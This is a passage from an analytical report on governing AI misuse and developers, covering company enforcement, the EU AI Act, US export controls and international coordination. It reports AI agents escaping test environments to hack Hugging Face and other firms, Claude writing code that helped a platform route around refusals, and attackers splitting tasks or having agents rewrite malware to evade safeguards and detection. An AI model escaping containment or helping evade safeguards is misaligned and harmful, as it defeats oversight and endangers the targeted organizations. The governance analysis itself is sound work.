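These numbers are not catch rates, because nobody knows how many attempts went unnoticed. Companies that find 100 criminal operations may have found 100 out of 110 or out of 10,000. In the example of the ten attackers, a catastrophe was likely if the police stopped 90 percent of attempts and very unlikely if they stopped 99.9 percent. The published evidence is not good enough to tell such rates apart.

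Detecting a single request can lead to wider enforcement. In May 2026, an automated filter at Anthropic blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned to alter how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spreads and evades immunity, and to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to American models from countries where the company offers no service. It banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and alerted the authorities and other AI companies.

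The platform's operator returned within days. The platform went on to use more permissive models from other companies for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developer described the task as reducing excessive refusals. The virus research continued. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm, and similar work could lead to better vaccines.

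In this case, the filter blocked every exchange that Anthropic linked to the original request. Beyond that, a company can only close accounts. It cannot search a laboratory or arrest anyone, and a government that pays for the research is unlikely to do either on the company's behalf.

Companies also miss a good deal of misuse. Some business customers have agreements under which the AI company keeps no record of their conversations, and the chikungunya platform used such a service to hide its content. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building spyware, but its safeguards were less consistent when he divided the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a victim's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds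 that attackers seldom stay on one platform and sometimes use several AI models, so each company may see only part of an operation.

A consultant who probably worked with Mali's national intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards, and had a warrant check removed from one part of it. Anthropic banned him, which interrupted his design work, but the finished system kept running because it used AI models on local computers. The Malian police were very unlikely to intervene because the state was the customer. Several other cases in Anthropic's account involved suspected Russian, Iranian or Chinese state interests, so better policing within those countries might not have helped.

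The record on fraud is more encouraging. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran romance and investment scams and sometimes impersonated the police. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, disrupted the network's use of ChatGPT, and warned other companies and the authorities. Some scammers will presumably find another tool, but making fraud slower and more expensive is worthwhile even if many frauds still succeed.

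Companies can also detect some material without guessing anyone's intentions. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the American clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation, and 12,614 of them came from matching uploaded files to known abuse images. File matching is of little use against newly generated images. Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making abuse images with AI. Those generators can run on private computers, where no company monitors their use.

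### How long the gatekeepers have

A developer's filters protect the public only while attackers cannot download an equally capable model. In November 2025, open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones, according to Bengio and colleagues, and the gap had been shrinking.

If a closed model acquires a dangerous skill in January and its developer blocks the misuse, people might still be able to download a model with the same skill before the end of the year. This is a general estimate, not one specific to biology or hacking, so the lag for the skill an attacker needs may be longer or shorter.

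A developer that publishes weights can give defenders some time to prepare. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.AI, before other users got access, and Z.AI published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

Tse and colleagues argue that the same model can be above or below the limit of acceptable risk, depending on how well a society can withstand the harm. But published weights reach every society at once, so a release date that suits the best-prepared country will be too early for others. A delay of a few months may be enough for a large bank with its own security team but far too short for a hospital that has nobody to install updates.

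The evidence suggests that enforcement is closer to working against fraud and much ordinary cybercrime, at least where companies and police cooperate. The situation for a pathogen that could kill billions is much closer to Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts. Users banned by AI companies return within days, some of them work for governments, and within months they may not need an account at all. Screening by DNA suppliers adds a barrier, but it doesn't cover every buyer.

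### Enforcing safety on developers

The European Union has the clearest legal powers over developers. Since August 2, 2025, its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. According to the Commission, these duties include notifying it when developers know they are developing such a model, and assessing and reducing the model's systemic risks. During that year, the Commission's AI Office held technical discussions with developers, most of whom signed a code of practice that explains how to comply.

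Enforcement became possible on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first test of the EU's AI rules came quickly, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face and three other firms. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) broke the news of the Commission's inquiry in October. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported on December 6 that formal investigations could begin that month.

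Most classifications count these incidents as accidents, since neither developer wanted its agents to attack anyone. It is less certain whether the Act covers them. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported that lawyers disagree about this, and some argue that an exemption for research protects this kind of testing. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over models that companies sell but weak powers over earlier experiments. That would be a serious gap, because an agent can escape before anyone has decided to release it.

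The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an assessment by the organization Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. For the next year, the Act will therefore give European regulators more power over a developer whose model might help hackers than over an employer whose software wrongly rejects applicants.

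Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. When they scored 12 frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the median score was 18 percent, partly because companies used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions. A company can lower its risk of these fines by promising less, so the law could even discourage precise promises.

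Congress has not settled how much power states should have to regulate AI. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on such regulation, but it did not become law.

In June 2026, the federal government showed that it could stop a model without a new law. On June 2, an executive order set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on the release of advanced models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreigner, including its own employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models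 off for everyone.

On June 26, the department allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to selected American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, DW reported. Anthropic then made four commitments to the government. One of them, according to GovCon Wire, was to give officials access to Anthropic's models before release so that they can evaluate them. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, and OpenAI agreed.

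The order was fast and effective, which few people who doubt that states can control AI companies would have predicted. But it was not much like regulation, because there was no rule a developer could have looked up to avoid the same treatment. Mayer Brown points out that the department had held since 2009 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department authority over such use. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. An unexpected letter is unlike the institutions Zwetsloot and Dafoe had in mind, whose rules everyone knows and at least grudgingly accepts.

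| Who | What they can compel | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documents, access to models, safety measures and fines | Probably too few staff, and a dispute about research |
| California | A published safety framework, with fines for violations | Companies choose what to promise |
| US Commerce Department | A license before foreigners can use a model | Contested legal authority and no published standard |
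| Private evaluators such as METR | Nothing | Developers decide what they can see |

Private evaluators can still have influence. METR saw nonpublic evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's risk assessment, and it publicly disagreed with part of the company's reasoning. But it needed Anthropic's cooperation to see that evidence, and Anthropic was free to ignore its opinion. Internal checks don't make up for these limits, since seven of the 12 frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored got zero for involving internal auditors.

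Europe is closer to working enforcement than to weak institutions, though the Commission has not yet fined anyone under these powers. The United States has plenty of power over developers but few settled rules for using it. In countries with neither the power nor the rules, safety still depends on what companies volunteer to do.

### Whether existing institutions adapt well enough

Some scholars think this picture is too gloomy because it concentrates on new laws for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, expect existing regulators to cope with most risks. Chesterman (2026) makes part of this case in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, arguing that courts and regulators can deal with bias and unsafe products by applying existing human rights norms and product liability law. In his view, AI mostly changes activities that some jurisdiction already covers. A few definitions need amending,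 such as the old rule in maritime law that a ship is a "manned" vessel, but legislators do this routinely.

Experience with crime gives some evidence that existing institutions can catch AI misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that criminals were adding AI to their existing methods instead of inventing new ones. If so, investigators who understand those methods should still recognize the crimes. Google also identified an attacker who had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and it believes the exploit was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks its discovery may have prevented this.

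The finding about old methods is more than a year old, and attackers have changed since then. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a shift from early experiments to AI use on an industrial scale. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in September, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. A Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products could detect its malware and rewrite it until they couldn't. This removed most of the time that defenders used to gain when they learned to recognize a tool.

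The argument for adaptation seems strong for harms that are individually limited, happen often and leave a victim who can complain, because courts and police can learn from the early cases. The argument is weaker where the first incident could be a catastrophe. Chesterman makes an exception for AI that people could not control or contain, which he thinks needs firm prohibitions that the world lacks. He also notes that governments are still struggling with the harms of social media after two decades of inaction, so even successful adaptation can be slow.

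### Coordinating between states

States have produced many declarations about AI but few obligations, and their interest in safety has fluctuated. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park led to new AI safety institutes on several continents, as Chesterman describes. By 2025, Britain and the United States had renamed theirs, and that year's summit was about "AI Action" instead of safety. Many attendees found it more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. Even a firm declaration would not restrain the developers in the launch game, because neither could be sure that the other would keep to it.

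The United Nations has set up an international scientific panel on AI, which first met in July 2026, but a body with real authority looks much harder to create. Chesterman, who worked on the UN's 2024 report on governing AI, recalls that states discussing the matter that year did not want an ambitious institution and had no money for one. Only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and about a hundred states had joined none.

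The Global Digital Compact, which states agreed to in 2024, shows how hard it is for governments to bind companies through diplomacy. States committed to making their own digital laws comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman thinks a few private firms make the most important decisions about advanced AI, such as what to build and when to release it. A treaty among states would therefore achieve little unless each state could also enforce it at home.

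Progress varies with what states have to give up. Government experts have met every year since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons, but Chesterman observes that the states most able to deploy them have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding limits. Keeping AI out of nuclear command seems to be gaining more support. The EU is another exception, since its AI Act binds 27 states and a common authority can enforce it. Bostrom's description of weak global governance closely fits AI regulation between the United States and China, but does not fit regulation within the EU very well.

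Non-binding declarations can lead to stricter obligations. Human rights law began with broad commitments that many states could accept, and became stricter over decades. Chesterman adds that major new institutions have usually needed a crisis, as when the League of Nations and the United Nations each followed a world war. The Montreal Protocol shows that states can sometimes act faster. But waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for the harms that concern Bostrom, because the crisis might be the devastation that the institutions were meant to prevent.

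Rivalry also gives governments a reason to weaken their existing rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticizes the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months, he notes, so a country that sacrifices safety for speed gets only a brief lead. That is a good objection to deregulation, but a government could also conclude from the same figures that even a short pause could lose the lead, because its rival is only months behind.

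The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, which it can do without China's agreement. Chesterman cites these controls as proof that states still have power over AI. But the controls also depend on who is in office. In January 2025, the Biden administration extended them to the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration then declined to enforce that rule but kept controls on chips.

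Suppose that in the launch game the risk of disaster is 20 percent and export controls permanently prevent the second developer from launching. The first developer can then expect a payoff of 0.80 if it launches now and 0.96 if it waits for the safety research, since it no longer has to share the prize, so it should wait. But if the controls only slow the rival down, so that it catches up while the first developer waits, waiting is worth 0.48 and the first developer should launch. Export controls could therefore make a race safer if they were completely effective and lasting, and if a single company held the lead. But several American companies compete with one another, and chip controls on China do not restrain them.

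The controls may do more to help companies catch misuse. If the controls slowed the Chinese companies that publish their models' weights, downloadable models could fall further behind closed ones, and the safeguards on closed models would protect people for longer. That gain would disappear if developers outside China published equally capable models.
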